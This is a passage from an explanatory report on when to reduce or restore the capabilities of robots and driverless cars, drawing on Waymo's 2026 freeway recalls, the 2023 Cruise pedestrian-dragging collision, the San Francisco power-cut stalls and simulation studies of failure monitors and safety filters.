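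Waymo could apply these limits before it had repaired the software because they did not depend on the cars judging water depth correctly. But the limits do depend on predicting where and when floods will occur. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that Waymo paused service in Georgia and Texas in May because its cars were entering flooded streets. This suggests the April limits did not keep every car out of floodwater, though some of those streets may have been slower roads that the limits did not cover.

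As of the May filing, Waymo was still developing the final remedy. The public record is unclear on whether Waymo has since finished it or lifted the temporary limits.

### Waymo's freeway limits

Waymo restricted freeway driving twice in the spring of 2026. One of its cars drove past ramp closure signs into a planned construction zone in Phoenix on 11 April, and five more did so on 19 April. The company's Field Safety Committee began reviewing these events on 20 April and restricted freeway driving until Waymo had improved how its operations handled closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed lanes. The next day the committee restricted freeway driving again, this time until engineers had found and addressed the root causes.

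Waymo gave this account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which it filed in June and amended in July for a recall of 3,871 vehicles. The filing does not give the exact terms of either restriction. CBS News reports that the second restriction amounted to a pause in freeway rides in San Francisco, Los Angeles, Phoenix and Miami. The cars continued to operate on other streets.

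That limit made some rides much longer. When Waymo introduced freeway rides, travel times in the Bay Area fell by as much as 50%, according to *Self-Driving Cars on U.S. Freeways*. Avoiding freeways could therefore turn a 30-minute ride into an hour-long one.

Waymo began installing new software on 16 June, started to resume freeway driving on 25 June, and had updated every driverless car by 29 June. The software recognises construction zones better, gives them more weight relative to other freeway hazards, and slows the car when it detects that the car may be in one. Waymo also changed its operations so that staff can identify planned closures and give a car more remote assistance if it enters one. Engadget's *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* reports that robotaxis returned to Phoenix freeways first, and that Waymo said Miami, Los Angeles and the Bay Area would follow soon.

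The problem came back in the autumn, when Waymo recorded eight incidents in closed freeway lanes between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). None caused a collision or injury. Waymo listed 13 spring incidents by date over 38 days, compared with 11 over 40 days in the autumn. The software had not removed the hazard, but it may still have helped. The two counts are hard to compare because the number of freeway miles may have changed and several cars often entered the same closure.

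On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred driverless Waymo cars from all of the state's freeways. Waymo then stopped offering freeway rides in its other US markets. On 19 November, it filed a new recall of 4,488 vehicles. At the end of November, the freeway limits were still in force, and Rivers reports that Waymo had no final remedy. Waymo planned to continue testing on freeways with specialists behind the wheel, so humans would supervise the cars where they had previously driven on their own.

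### Which limits people imposed and which were automatic

| Limit on Waymo's cars | Who or what imposed it | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Flood-related weather and map limits | Waymo's staff | From 20 April 2026, at risky times and places |
| Freeway restrictions in April and May | Waymo's Field Safety Committee | Until Waymo had made specified corrections |
| California freeway ban | The state's Department of Motor Vehicles | From 11 November 2026 |
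| Halt on other US freeways | Waymo | From November 2026 |
| Slower driving in fog or heavy rain | The car's software | As conditions worsen |
| Slower driving in a possible construction zone | The car's software, since the June update | When the car detects signs of a zone |
| Minimal risk condition | The car's software | When conditions fall outside the current limits |

The weather limits may combine both kinds, since staff can write a rule that software then applies whenever a forecast meets its conditions. Waymo does not explain in its filing how much of that process is automatic.

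People imposed the broadest limits, and only after cars had entered floods or closed lanes. In Phoenix, the committee began its review nine days after the first car entered a construction zone, and by then five more had done the same. The committee restricted freeway driving the same day it met about the Bay Area incidents. Most of the delay in April therefore came before the decision, and an earlier alarm could have shortened it.

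The automatic limits act much faster but depend on the car recognising the danger. Waymo attributed the May incidents partly to cars failing to recognise a construction zone. A rule that slows the car when it detects such a zone won't work if the car misses the zone, while a ban on freeway driving works whether or not the car detects the danger.

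## How a reduction can cause harm or cost more than it saves

A reduction improves safety only if the robot is less dangerous in the reduced mode. Stopping an arm bolted to an empty bench nearly always makes it less dangerous. But an arm that has pinned someone's hand to the bench may keep pressing after it stops, and a vacuum gripper that loses power can drop whatever it is holding.

### When stopping is dangerous

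IEC 60204-1, the standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three kinds of stop. A category 0 stop cuts power to the motors immediately. A category 1 stop brings the machine to rest under control and then cuts power, and a category 2 stop brings it to rest and leaves the power on. Most fixed arms have brakes that hold the joints without power, so all three stops leave the arm still.

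A standing humanoid falls over if its motors lose power. If one 1.6 m tall tipped over like a rigid pole, its head would hit the floor at about 6.9 m/s, nearly seven times the speed of the illustrative arm. A real one would probably crumple at the knees and land more slowly, but someone standing 1.20 m away, the separation configured for that arm, would still be within reach of the fall.

A category 1 stop therefore works for a humanoid only if the robot first gets into a posture it can hold without power, such as sitting. A category 2 stop lets the robot stand still, but its balance controller has to keep working throughout the stop. ISO has begun a separate standard, ISO 25785-1, for industrial mobile robots that need active control to stay upright. Whatever the standard's final wording, a safe stop needs a balance controller that still works when the main policy has failed, and a stable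 posture the robot can reach from any point in its stride. The robot also has to confirm that it has reached that posture before the power goes off, and people need to stay out of the area where it could fall.

| Robot | What can happen if it simply stops | What a safer stop needs |
|---|---|---|
| Arm holding a hot pan | It drops the pan, or holds it next to someone | A grip that survives a power loss, and somewhere to put the pan |
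| Humanoid in mid-stride | It falls | A working balance controller and a stable posture |
| Drone 20 m up | It falls and hits the ground at up to 20 m/s | Enough power to land, and clear ground |
| Car in a fast lane | Another driver runs into it | Enough control to reach the roadside |

In the last row's scenario, a driver travelling at 25 m/s (90 km/h) who reacts in 1.5 s and brakes at 6 m/s² needs about 90 m to stop. If a bend hides the stationary car until the driver is 60 m away, the driver hits it at about 19 m/s. Pulling over first would avoid that collision, but a car can pull over safely only if it correctly detects what is around it and underneath it.

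### The Cruise collision

On 2 October 2023, a driverless car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, seriously injured a pedestrian in San Francisco, partly through a manoeuvre meant to reduce risk. Cruise (2024) released an investigation by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, with a technical analysis by the engineering firm Exponent.

A human driver in the next lane struck the woman first and threw her into the path of the Cruise car. The Cruise car hit her at about 18.6 mph, ran over her and stopped 1.78 s after the impact. About a twentieth of a second later, it began pulling over, dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph.

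Exponent traced the car's second movement to its software misclassifying the impact. Just before the impact, the lidar sensors that the collision software relied on had only the woman's raised leg in view, so the software placed her beside the car instead of in front of it. It therefore classified the impact as a side collision, after which it was programmed to pull over instead of making an emergency stop. The car was already in the outermost lane, where it was supposed to stop, but its map mislabelled the edge of that lane, so the software did not recognise the position as a stopping place.

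The car stopped only because the woman's body was resisting its movement. This made one rear wheel turn by a different amount from the others, and a wheel-speed check that was never meant to detect people treated the mismatch as a fault. According to *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024), the car might otherwise have dragged her for up to 100 feet.

Cruise had ranked its cars' faults in five levels by how much driving ability was left. At the first level the car finished its shift, at the third it pulled over, and at the fifth it stopped in its lane. This is a sensible way to choose a response to a broken sensor, but it doesn't account for what the car may have hit. This car had no fault before the collision, and its safest response afterwards was to stay where it was.

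Koopman argues that a minimal risk condition is only a stable stop, despite its name. He says a car should not move after a collision until it has accounted for every vulnerable person nearby, including anyone who might be underneath it. Cruise's remote staff connected to the car within about five seconds, but it was already moving by then. Koopman thinks a short wait for them would have been justified even if it held up traffic. He also suggests that Cruise may have designed its cars to clear the road quickly because people had criticised the company for stranded cars.

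Cruise recalled the collision software in all 950 of its driverless systems, and its *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) said that with the update, the car in the original collision would have remained stationary. Cruise estimated that a similar collision with a risk of serious injury could happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Its cars had driven a little over five million miles in total. The chance of at least one such collision over that distance was about 39% if the true interval was 10 million miles, and about 5% if it was 100 million. Either way, the company could have driven for years without testing this part of its stopping procedure on the road.

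### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to roughly 30% of San Francisco, according to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority. Traffic lights went dark, and Waymo cars blocked traffic by stopping in the road.

Waymo had programmed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), a car would also sometimes ask remote staff to confirm that it was safe to go. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but the requests came in faster than staff could answer them, and cars waiting for an answer added to the congestion. The Voice of San Francisco reported that a Waymo director told city supervisors the cars had coped at first and that the difficulty came as the outage continued into the evening.

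A small increase in requests can cause a large backlog. Suppose 300 cars each meet six dark signals an hour and ask for help at 5% of them. If the staff can answer 120 requests an hour, they can handle the resulting 90, and few cars wait long. If the cars begin to ask at 10% of the signals, requests rise to 180 an hour. The backlog then grows until about 100 cars are standing still and the other 200 make only as many requests as the staff can answer. Each stopped car waits about 50 minutes.

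No test of a single car would reveal this. If each car stalled independently for ten minutes once per 1,000 hours, a fleet of 300 would have an average of 0.05 cars stalled at any moment. In the power cut, cars across the city were running the same software under the same unusual condition, so they needed help at the same time. Waymo had introduced the confirmation checks early in its deployment, and they had worked in smaller outages. Philip Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the cars' software did not appear to have failed and called the episode an "operational management failure".

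Stanford CIS, a law and technology centre, observed that some of the stalled robotaxis were also blocking each other, so staff might have had to free them in a particular order. That is hard to do if the remote-assistance system handles each car separately.

Much of the burden fell on other people. City dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, and in at least one case emergency staff waited 53 minutes on hold, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*. Wang (2026), in *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*, reported that a city supervisor described fire trucks and buses stuck behind the cars. Waymo told the state regulator that its cars had obstructed first responders in a "small number of instances", but Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026)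 reported that the company did not disclose how many had stalled. The number matters for planning because cars would stall in the same way in a larger disaster, when blocked roads would do more harm. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) raised the prospect of hundreds of stalled robotaxis blocking the way during an earthquake, flood or fire.

Waymo eventually paused the service, directed its cars to pull over and park, and brought them back to depots in waves. This limited the cars more than the confirmation checks had, but did less harm because it cleared the lanes. Afterwards, Waymo began sending its cars information about regional outages so that they would cross dark junctions "more decisively". It also said it would improve its emergency procedures and update its training for first responders.

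The software change removes some of the caution that caused the backlog. It could also make crossings more dangerous, depending on how often remote staff had stopped a car from crossing unsafely, but Waymo's account doesn't include that figure. Waymo could instead keep the check for unusual junctions and have extra staff on call, or have each car wait at the kerb before the junction instead of in it.

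### What a false alarm costs

Most unnecessary stops only waste time, but the wasted time can outweigh the benefit of the true alarms. Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026) measured this in *RESCUE* by running two VLA policies, OpenVLA-OFT and π0.5, on simulated tabletop tasks. They saved the complete state of the robot, scene and policy every eight or ten steps, then restored the saved states and tried different responses from each. This gave 128,340 branches from 1,562 original runs.

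One response was to carry on, and another was a fixed recovery routine in which the arm froze, sometimes let go of the object, backed away and returned control to the policy. In the main test of OpenVLA-OFT, only 14 of the 66 failed runs ever passed through a saved state from which carrying on would probably have succeeded at least half the time. With the recovery routine, the number rose to 33. For π0.5, it was 25 of 55 with either response. When the researchers weakened OpenVLA-OFT by adding noise to its movements, the routine reduced the number of recoverable failures from 50 to 43 in one set and from 51 to 41 in another. The same routine can therefore help one robot and hinder another, so an owner should test it again after an update.

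The third response was to stop, reset the scene and start again. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues calculated its value instead of simulating it. They derived the break-even false-alarm rate, the share of otherwise successful runs that a monitor can stop before its alarms cost more than they save. With simpler symbols than theirs, it is

f = [p / (1 − p)] × [d × c × (T − t)] / [1 + c × (u − s) + C]

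- p is the share of runs that fail, so p / (1 − p) is the number of failures per success.
- d is the share of failures that the monitor detects.
- c is the cost of one time step, measured in resets.
- T is the length of a failed run and t is the moment of the alarm, so c × (T − t) is the time saved by stopping early.
- The 1 is the reset that a false alarm causes.
- u is the moment of the false alarm and s is how long the run would have taken to succeed, so c × (u − s) subtracts the time that the stopped run no longer uses.
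- C is the average cost of completing the task from a fresh start without ever intervening.

Per run, correct alarms save p × d × saving on average, and false alarms lose (1 − p) × f × loss. The monitor breaks even when the two are equal. Suppose 10% of runs fail (p), the monitor detects 90% of the failures (d), each detection saves 0.4 resets, and each false alarm loses 1.2. The break-even rate of false alarms among successful runs is then f = (0.1 / 0.9) × (0.9 × 0.4) / 1.2, or 3.3%. If only 2% of runs fail, it falls to 0.6%, because there are far more successful runs for each failure.

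The highest tolerable false-alarm rate in the two main tests was only 2.0% to 3.3%, even for an ideal detector that recognises every failure at the first step. Real monitors did worse. One raised an alarm when the arm had hardly moved for some time, and its designers set the threshold for 5% false alarms.

| | OpenVLA-OFT | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Runs that failed | 13.7% | 11.4% |
| Failures detected | 88% | 52% |
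| Average alarm in a failed run, out of 220 steps | Step 133 | Step 129 |
| Break-even false-alarm rate | 1.0% | 0.45% |
| Actual false-alarm rate | 7.3% | 7.0% |

With OpenVLA-OFT, each true alarm came so late that it saved only about 0.09 resets, while each false one lost about 1.24. Acting on the alarms required an extra 0.08 resets per completed task. A rule that stopped every run at step 168, regardless of what the robot was doing, required almost no extra resets. In the main tests, none of the monitors clearly did better than leaving the robot alone.

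Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues compared five of the usual measures of detection and timing, which favoured the real monitors in 61 of 75 comparisons. When judged by cost, the monitors did not beat leaving the robot alone in any of 15 comparisons. These results differ partly because every failed run lasted the full 220 steps, so a score that only counted elapsed steps could separate failures from successes perfectly.

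When the researchers weakened OpenVLA-OFT until about a third of its runs failed, acting on alarms from a monitor modelled on *SAFE* reduced the cost in some tests. Using the recovery routine instead of a reset cut the extra cost of false alarms by a factor of 3 to 13, but not enough to show a benefit in the main tests. An owner whose robot seldom fails should therefore look for a less costly response to alarms as well as a better monitor.

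### How the price of harm changes the answer

*RESCUE* counts only time and resets as losses, not injury, broken goods or damage to the robot. All 262 failures were runs in which the simulated robot ran out of time. The result is good evidence that a monitor can waste time on a harmless task, but it does not show that an owner should ignore alarms near people.

Including harm in the calculation can reverse the conclusion. In the example with 2% failures, suppose that each detected failure also avoids harm equivalent to 10 resets. The saving rises from 0.4 to 10.4, and the break-even rate rises from 0.6% to about 16%. That estimate is slightly too high because the new attempt after a false alarm can also end in harm. Accounting for this raises the loss per false alarm from 1.2 to about 1.4 and lowers the break-even rate to 14%. The table includes this correction and keeps the other values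 the same.

| Harm avoided per detected failure, in resets | Break-even if 2% of runs fail | Break-even if 10% fail |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.6% | 3.3% |
| 1 | 2.1% | 11% |
| 3 | 5.0% | 22% |
| 10 | 14% | 45% |
| 100 | 57% | 82% |

As harm is given more weight, the break-even rate approaches 90%, the share of failures that the monitor detects. At that limit, acting on the alarms is worthwhile as long as they are more common in failing runs than in successful ones.

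Preventing a small amount of harm would be enough to justify the monitor in *RESCUE*. With the published inputs for OpenVLA-OFT, its alarms would break even if each detected failure also avoided harm equivalent to about 0.6 resets. For π0.5, the figure is about 1.4. *RESCUE* values a typical successful run at a tenth of a reset, so 0.6 resets is the time of about six such runs, and one crushed product could easily cost more than that.

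The harm figure is an average over all failures, most of which hurt nobody. If one failure in 1,000 causes an injury that the owner considers as bad as 10,000 resets, the average harm is 10 resets. If only one failure in 10,000 does, the average is 1, and the break-even rate falls from 14% to about 2%. Few owners could say which injury rate is right, since injuries are too rare to count. They could still calculate the break-even rate for both and see whether their monitor passes in each case.

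The calculation also assumes that the stop comes before the harm and causes none of its own. Suppose every stop, whether the alarm is true or false, causes harm worth 5 resets on average, perhaps because the robot sometimes drops its load. In the case where a stop avoids harm worth 10 resets, the saving from a true alarm falls from 10.4 to 5.4 and the loss from a false alarm rises from 1.4 to 6.4. The break-even rate drops from 14% to 1.5%. Making the stop safer could therefore help this robot more than improving its monitor.

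### Safety filters that disrupt the policy

A safety filter lets the robot keep running but can leave it unable to do its work. Each correction moves the arm away from the path the policy would have taken. After a few corrections, the arm may be in a position that never appeared in the training data, where the policy's next action is unreliable.

Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Intervention-Robust VLA*, tested this on a real arm with two policies and two tasks, with an obstacle blocking the direct path in every run. The filter modelled the end of the arm and the obstacle as ellipsoids and altered a command only when the command would have brought them too close together. The arm hit the obstacle in every run without the filter and in none with it.

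| Task success with the obstacle in the way | No filter | Filter | Filter and varied training |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5, sponge into basket | 30% | 5% | 65% |
| π0.5, closing a drawer | 45% | 5% | 75% |
| GR00T N1.5, sponge into basket | 35% | 40% | 75% |
| GR00T N1.5, closing a drawer | 70% | 40% | 70% |

Every success without the filter involved a collision, so the filter did not prevent any safe successes. But an owner who added it to π0.5 to keep the robot working would have had a robot that failed 19 times in 20. With the filter, GR00T did slightly better on one task and clearly worse on the other. Each figure comes from only 20 runs, so a difference of one success, like the one between 35% and 40%, could easily be due to chance. Zero collisions in 20 runs is still compatible with a true collision rate of up to about 14%.

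The last column shows the remedy. Huang and colleagues replaced 150 ordinary demonstrations with 150 in which the arm reached its goal by curved or offset paths, with no obstacle in the way. The training data then covered more of the positions the filter might push the arm into. Demonstrations of the arm going round obstacles worked as well or better, with success rates of 75% to 90%, but to record them a developer has to know the likely obstacles in advance.

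The filter was still needed after the varied training. On the sponge task, π0.5 trained on varied paths but run without the filter avoided collisions in 80% of runs with familiar obstacles and 50% with unfamiliar ones. An owner who plans to add a filter as a reduction should therefore collect the varied demonstrations before release, while there is time to retrain. Another kind of filter brakes the arm along its intended path, which keeps it in familiar positions. This works well if the obstacle is likely to move away, but the arm will wait forever if the obstacle stays where it is.

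Whichever filter the owner adds, the figure to compare is success without violations, as it is for an update.

### Costs that fall on other people

Reducing a robot's capabilities may shift its work to people. If a warehouse withdraws the robots that lift 20 kg boxes, its workers have to lift the boxes, and the injuries may change from crushed fingers to strained backs. The robots' incident rate improves even if workers are hurt lifting, so the owner has to include those injuries in the comparison to see whether anyone is safer.

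A company that pauses its driverless cars may also cause more crashes than it prevents. Teoh and colleagues found about 1.3 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.0 for human drivers. At those rates, a pause that moved a million miles of travel to human drivers would add about 2.7 crashes. The pause would reduce the total only if the fault behind it would have caused more than that. Some passengers would take a bus or stay at home, which lowers the 2.7 figure. The count also treats all crashes alike, so it could be misleading if the fault tends to cause unusually serious ones.

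A person who cannot lift a spoon may depend on a robot arm to eat, and a blind person may depend on driverless cars to get to work. For them, a week without the robot can be worse than the small risk that prompted its withdrawal. The owner could arrange a human replacement before imposing the limit, or keep the service running in a slower form. The owner could also ask users how badly a missed meal or appointment would affect them, since they can judge this better than the manufacturer.

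People may switch off a reduction that interrupts them too often. Suppose a strict speed cap would prevent 80% of injuries, but supervisors switch it off on 40% of shifts because it makes the robot too slow. It then prevents only 48%. A milder cap that would prevent 60% and is never switched off prevents more injuries. This comparison assumes that the risk is the same on every shift, but it is probably higher on busy shifts, when supervisors are most tempted to switch off the cap. If the switch also disables other protective functions, the robot could end up more dangerous than it was before the cap. An owner can log every override and treat a rising count as a sign that the limit is too disruptive for the people who work with it.

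People can also trigger a reduced mode on purpose. If a robot reliably stops for some condition, anyone who can create that condition can stop the robot, whether as a joke, as a protest or to steal its load. Making the robot less sensitive would weaken its protection for everyone else, so it is usually better to make the stop less useful to an attacker, for example by having the robot wait out of the way with its load locked. An operator should also limit how many robots one signal can stop, and require authentication for any command that arrives over a network.

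### The case for reducing anyway

Most of the problems a reduction causes can be corrected later. A delayed parcel can arrive the next day and an idle robot can go back to work, but a crushed hand cannot be restored. When the owner is unsure whether a fault exists, a temporary limit also gives them time to find out, which continued operation may not.

Suppose an update has a 5% chance of containing a fault that would cause one serious injury during the two weeks needed to test it. Limiting the robot for those two weeks would prevent the injury but cost $20,000 in lost work. On expected cost, the limit is worth imposing if the owner values preventing the injury at more than $400,000. But the people who could be injured are often not the ones who save $20,000 by going without the limit. A warehouse worker or a pedestrian did not agree to exchange their safety for faster deliveries, which is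 a reason to favour the limit even when the expected costs are nearly equal.

Shared software strengthens the case because it can make many robots fail at once. Suppose that each of 1,000 robots has a one in 1,000 chance of a dangerous failure on any given day. If the failures are independent, there is about one a day, and the chance of ten or more on the same day is about one in nine million. If all the robots have the same fault and meet the condition that triggers it at the same time, all 1,000 fail together, on average once every 1,000 days. The average is still one failure a day, but no hospital or repair team could cope with 1,000 on the same day.

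It also means that one accident is evidence about every robot with the same software. Cruise's chief executive called the October collision an extremely rare event, and the company kept its fleet running. Koopman argues that it should have suspended operations. California's regulator suspended Cruise's driverless permits 22 days after the collision, and Cruise paused the rest of its driverless fleet two days later. By Cruise's own estimate, such a collision would happen at most once every ten million miles on average, so another was unlikely in those three weeks. But Cruise finished that estimate only on the day it paused the fleet, so it could not have relied on the estimate when it first decided to keep the fleet running.

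The robots also share the software that runs the reduced mode, so many can enter it at once, as hundreds may have done during the San Francisco power cut. An operator that can stop its whole fleet with one command should test that command on the whole fleet, at least in simulation, and check where the robots would end up. Where the danger is not immediate, the operator can bring the robots in one group at a time and keep enough staff free to help any that get stuck.

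## Restoring capability, and who may decide

An owner can justify a speed cap with one bad stop test, but lifting the cap requires evidence of how the robot behaves at full speed, which a capped robot does not produce. Suppose the illustrative arm runs for 1,000 hours at 0.72 m/s without a near miss. The fault may be gone, or it may still be there and the cap may be preventing near misses. Waymo likewise can't show that its cars handle freeway closures while they stay off freeways.

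Near misses can also fall after a limit for reasons unrelated to it. Owners tend to impose limits after a bad month, and some bad months happen by chance. If 20 sites average four near misses a month each, there is about a 65% chance that at least one of them will have eight or more in a given month, even if nothing has changed. That site will probably have about four the next month, with or without a limit.

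People may also get used to the slower robot. If workers have started to reach past an arm because it moves slowly, restoring its speed exposes them to more danger than they faced before the cap. The owner should watch how people approach the arm before lifting the cap, and tell them on the day the speed changes.

### From the cause to a trial

To restore capability, engineers first find and correct the cause of the drift. In the illustrative cell, they might trace the extra 0.10 s of delay to a software update and release a corrected version. They then remeasure the margin at full speed and full load, with nobody in the cell and the computer warm. If the reaction time is now 0.11 s and the stopping values match the baseline, the required separation is 1.12 m and the margin is 0.08 m. This is less than the original margin of 0.11 m, but every value is within the limits in the baseline record.

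This test exposes nobody to a moving arm. To check a learned policy's decisions, the developer can replay the incidents that led to the limit and run the policy in simulation, but eventually some robots have to work at full capability among people.

If nobody has found the cause, a fault that disappeared by itself may also return by itself. The owner can either keep the limit, or replace the most likely part and run a longer trial. Even a plausible diagnosis can be incomplete, as Waymo found when its cars entered closed freeway lanes again after the June update.

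The owner can run this trial like a staged release, placing some of the first robots at hard sites and writing down the criteria for stopping or expanding the trial. The CUSUM test can keep running afterwards, since a trial of a few weeks won't reveal a slow decline.

### How long the trial has to run

To show with 95% confidence that near misses are rarer than one per 500 hours, the baseline rate of the illustrative fleet, the owner could require a trial with no near misses. If near misses occur independently at a rate r, the chance of none in T hours is e^(−rT). At one per 500 hours, that chance falls to 5% after 1,500 hours, which 20 robots working 10 hours a day complete in 7.5 days.

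The trial is quick, but it rejects most fleets that deserve to pass. Robots exactly back at the baseline rate would pass only 5% of the time, and robots with half that rate only 22%. The trial therefore has to allow some near misses and run longer. If it allows ten in 8,480 hours, robots with half the baseline rate pass 77% of the time. The longer trial does not help robots exactly at the baseline, which still pass only 5% of the time because their rate is no lower than the baseline.

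The owner therefore also has to test against a rate somewhat worse than the baseline. The trials in this table are designed to rule out a doubling of the baseline rate, to one near miss per 250 hours. A robot whose rate has doubled has a 5% chance of passing each trial.

| Near misses allowed | Robot-hours | Days for 20 robots | Chance that robots at the baseline pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 750 | 4 | 22% |
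| 3 | 1,940 | 10 | 46% |
| 5 | 2,630 | 13 | 57% |
| 10 | 4,240 | 21 | 77% |
| 17 | 6,370 | 32 | 90% |

Allowing ten near misses is a reasonable compromise if the owner can wait three weeks. The owner can stop the trial at the eleventh, which robots with the doubled rate would reach after about 14 days on average. At the illustrative fleet's earlier ratio of one injury for every 2,000 near misses, even the full trial at the doubled rate would cause fewer than 0.01 injuries on average. A fleet whose near misses are more often serious would need a stricter trial or more testing without people nearby.

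An owner whose robots fail the trial should look for the cause again before repeating it, because robots with the doubled rate have about a 40% chance of passing at least once in ten attempts.

### Separate thresholds for reducing and restoring

Some limits depend on a measurement that the robot repeats all day. Suppose a monitor measures reaction time every minute, with a random error of 4 ms (one standard deviation), and caps the robot's speed whenever the reading exceeds 120 ms. If the true value is 120 ms, about half the readings exceed the limit, and the robot changes speed about 30 times an hour. People nearby can't predict how fast it will move, and the policy has to handle repeated changes in timing.

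Setting a lower threshold for restoring full speed largely prevents this. If the cap applies above 120 ms and lifts only below 105 ms, the same robot would wrongly return to full speed about once in 190 hours of running. The designer can make such errors even rarer by requiring ten consecutive readings below 105 ms. A robot that has really recovered to 100 ms would then wait only about 20 minutes.

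Separate thresholds do not help when the limit relieves the symptom without removing the cause. If rest periods let an overheated computer cool, its reaction time improves, the limit lifts and the computer overheats again. The log then shows limits at regular intervals, which will continue until the robot gets a better fan.

### Limits that nobody reviews

The opposite failure is keeping a limit after the reason for it has gone. People may be blamed for the next accident if they lift a limit, but few are blamed for leaving one in place. The lost output compounds, so ten limits that each reduce output by 3% together reduce it by about 26%, even if each loss seemed too small to discuss. Staff then have a stronger motive to bypass all the limits, including any that still protect people.

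Each limit should therefore have a recorded cause, an owner, a test for lifting it and a review date. A missed review should not lift the limit automatically, because missing a review is not evidence that the robot is safe. The decision should instead go to a more senior person, along with a summary of the limit's downsides so far.

### Who is best placed to decide

| | Speed | Knowledge of local conditions | Commercial interest | Security |
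|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot's software | Under a second | Only what its sensors detect | Indirect, through the developer's choice of thresholds | Needs no network, but faulty sensors can mislead it |
| Site operator | Minutes to hours | Best | Loses output during the limit | Hard to attack remotely, but staff can bypass limits |
| Manufacturer, remotely | Minutes, if the robot is online | Poor, but has data from many sites | May lose sales by admitting a fault | One stolen credential could affect the whole fleet |
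| Regulator | Days to months | Usually poor | No sales to protect | Usually acts through orders, not direct control |

Only the robot's software can react in time when a person is half a second from the arm, but it can't reliably judge its own recovery if the fault may be in the sensors it would use to check. The site operator knows about local changes, such as a new shelf or temporary workers, but has production targets to meet and may not know that 50 other sites had the same near miss last week. The manufacturer can recognise a pattern across the fleet but may not know that a particular robot works beside a school.

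Regulators are usually slower, although the delay varies. California took 22 days to act after the Cruise collision but two days after Waymo's last freeway incidents. A regulator is most useful when the companies disagree with the people exposed to the robot, because it does not lose revenue when the robot's capabilities are limited. It may still be too cautious about restoring them, because the public is more likely to notice an accident afterward than the drawbacks of a long delay.

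A workable arrangement is to let any party, including the manufacturer and the operator, impose a limit, apply the strictest limit in force, and lift each limit only when the party that imposed it agrees. For a software fault, the manufacturer would supply evidence that the correction works, and the operator would confirm that the site still matches the assumptions made about it. But the manufacturer could then refuse to lift a limit until the operator buys a service contract. The operator therefore needs written criteria for lifting limits, and a written deadline for each decision, before buying the robot.

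Commands to reduce a robot's capabilities and commands to restore them also carry different security risks. A forged reduction can stop a hospital's deliveries, while a forged restoration can return a faulty robot arm to full speed beside a nurse. Both commands need authentication, and it makes sense to also require someone on site to confirm a restoration. This would delay a legitimate restoration by perhaps an hour, but it would prevent an attacker from restoring capabilities with only a stolen password.

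### Automatic reduction and human restoration

Under a common rule, software may reduce a robot's capability but only a person may restore it. The main argument for this is that lost time is easier to make up for than an injury, which is also the argument for reducing capability when in doubt. A person can also use information the robot lacks, such as a technician's report that parts for the brakes haven't arrived.

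*Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), usually called the Machinery Regulation, takes a similar approach to emergency stops. Releasing the stop button must not restart the machine; it may only allow someone to restart it. Normally, a person must also act deliberately to restart the machine after other stops or to change its operating conditions significantly. But a machine in automatic mode may do either by itself if this creates no hazard.

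As that exception suggests, the main objection to requiring approval is the number of requests. A robot arm that slows 200 times a shift as people walk past would need 200 approvals, and a supervisor who has approved 199 harmless requests is unlikely to examine the last one closely. Waiting for approval can also be dangerous, as when Waymo's cars blocked streets during the San Francisco power cut. And if the supervisor sees only the same readings as the software, requiring approval causes delay and brings in no new information.

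Who may restore a robot's capability should depend on whether the doubt concerns the surroundings or the robot itself. When an independent, working scanner shows that a person has left the area it monitors, a robot arm can return on its own to a speed already tested. If the robot slowed because its brakes, policy or sensors were in doubt, a person should decide whether to restore its speed, using evidence from outside the robot. Some cases fall between these. A camera that clears after fog may have recovered, or its lens may still be wet, so the robot should check it against another sensor before speeding up.

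### Notice, refusal and robots that are offline

A limit changes how people can rely on a robot, so they need to know what it will no longer do, why, and when somebody will review the decision. An urgent limit can take effect before people are notified, as long as the notice follows at once. If the robot works among other people, notifying only the account holder is not enough. A nurse, for example, can read on the robot's display that it no longer carries hot food. Someone who depends on the robot for meals needs a named person to call.

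UN Regulation No. 156, on vehicle software updates, already requires some of this for cars. Before an update, the manufacturer has to tell the user what it is for, what it changes, how long it will take and which functions will be unavailable.

Owners sometimes have good reasons to refuse an update. A factory may have spent weeks testing the current version with its own grippers, and a new version would make those results out of date. But the people near the robot had no say in keeping the old fault. Owners could therefore be allowed to refuse new features, and to postpone a safety correction if the robot runs under a suitable limit until the correction is installed. This works only if the manufacturer releases corrections separately from features. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, whose main duties begin in December 2027, requires this for security updates where technically feasible.

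Alt, Burns-Mill and Nelson, who are launching a laboratory for the safety of AI in robots, point out that shutting down or reconfiguring a fleet of offline robots may require visits to many warehouses, hospitals and homes, which limits how quickly anyone can act. They add that keeping every robot permanently connected creates security and privacy risks.

Suppose 100 robots connect once a month, work ten hours a day and have a fault that causes one serious event per 10,000 hours of work. A remote limit takes 15 days on average to reach them, during which they cause about 1.5 serious events. The manufacturer could instead make permission for full capability expire seven days after each connection, which would put the robot in a reduced mode until it connects again. If the reduced mode prevents the fault from causing harm, the expected number of serious events falls to about 0.08. But unless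 the owners connect more often, their robots spend 23 days of every 30 in the reduced mode. A network failure could also restrict a whole fleet of healthy robots. An expiry period therefore suits a robot that is dangerous without recent corrections better than one that somebody needs to help them eat.

### EU law on machinery

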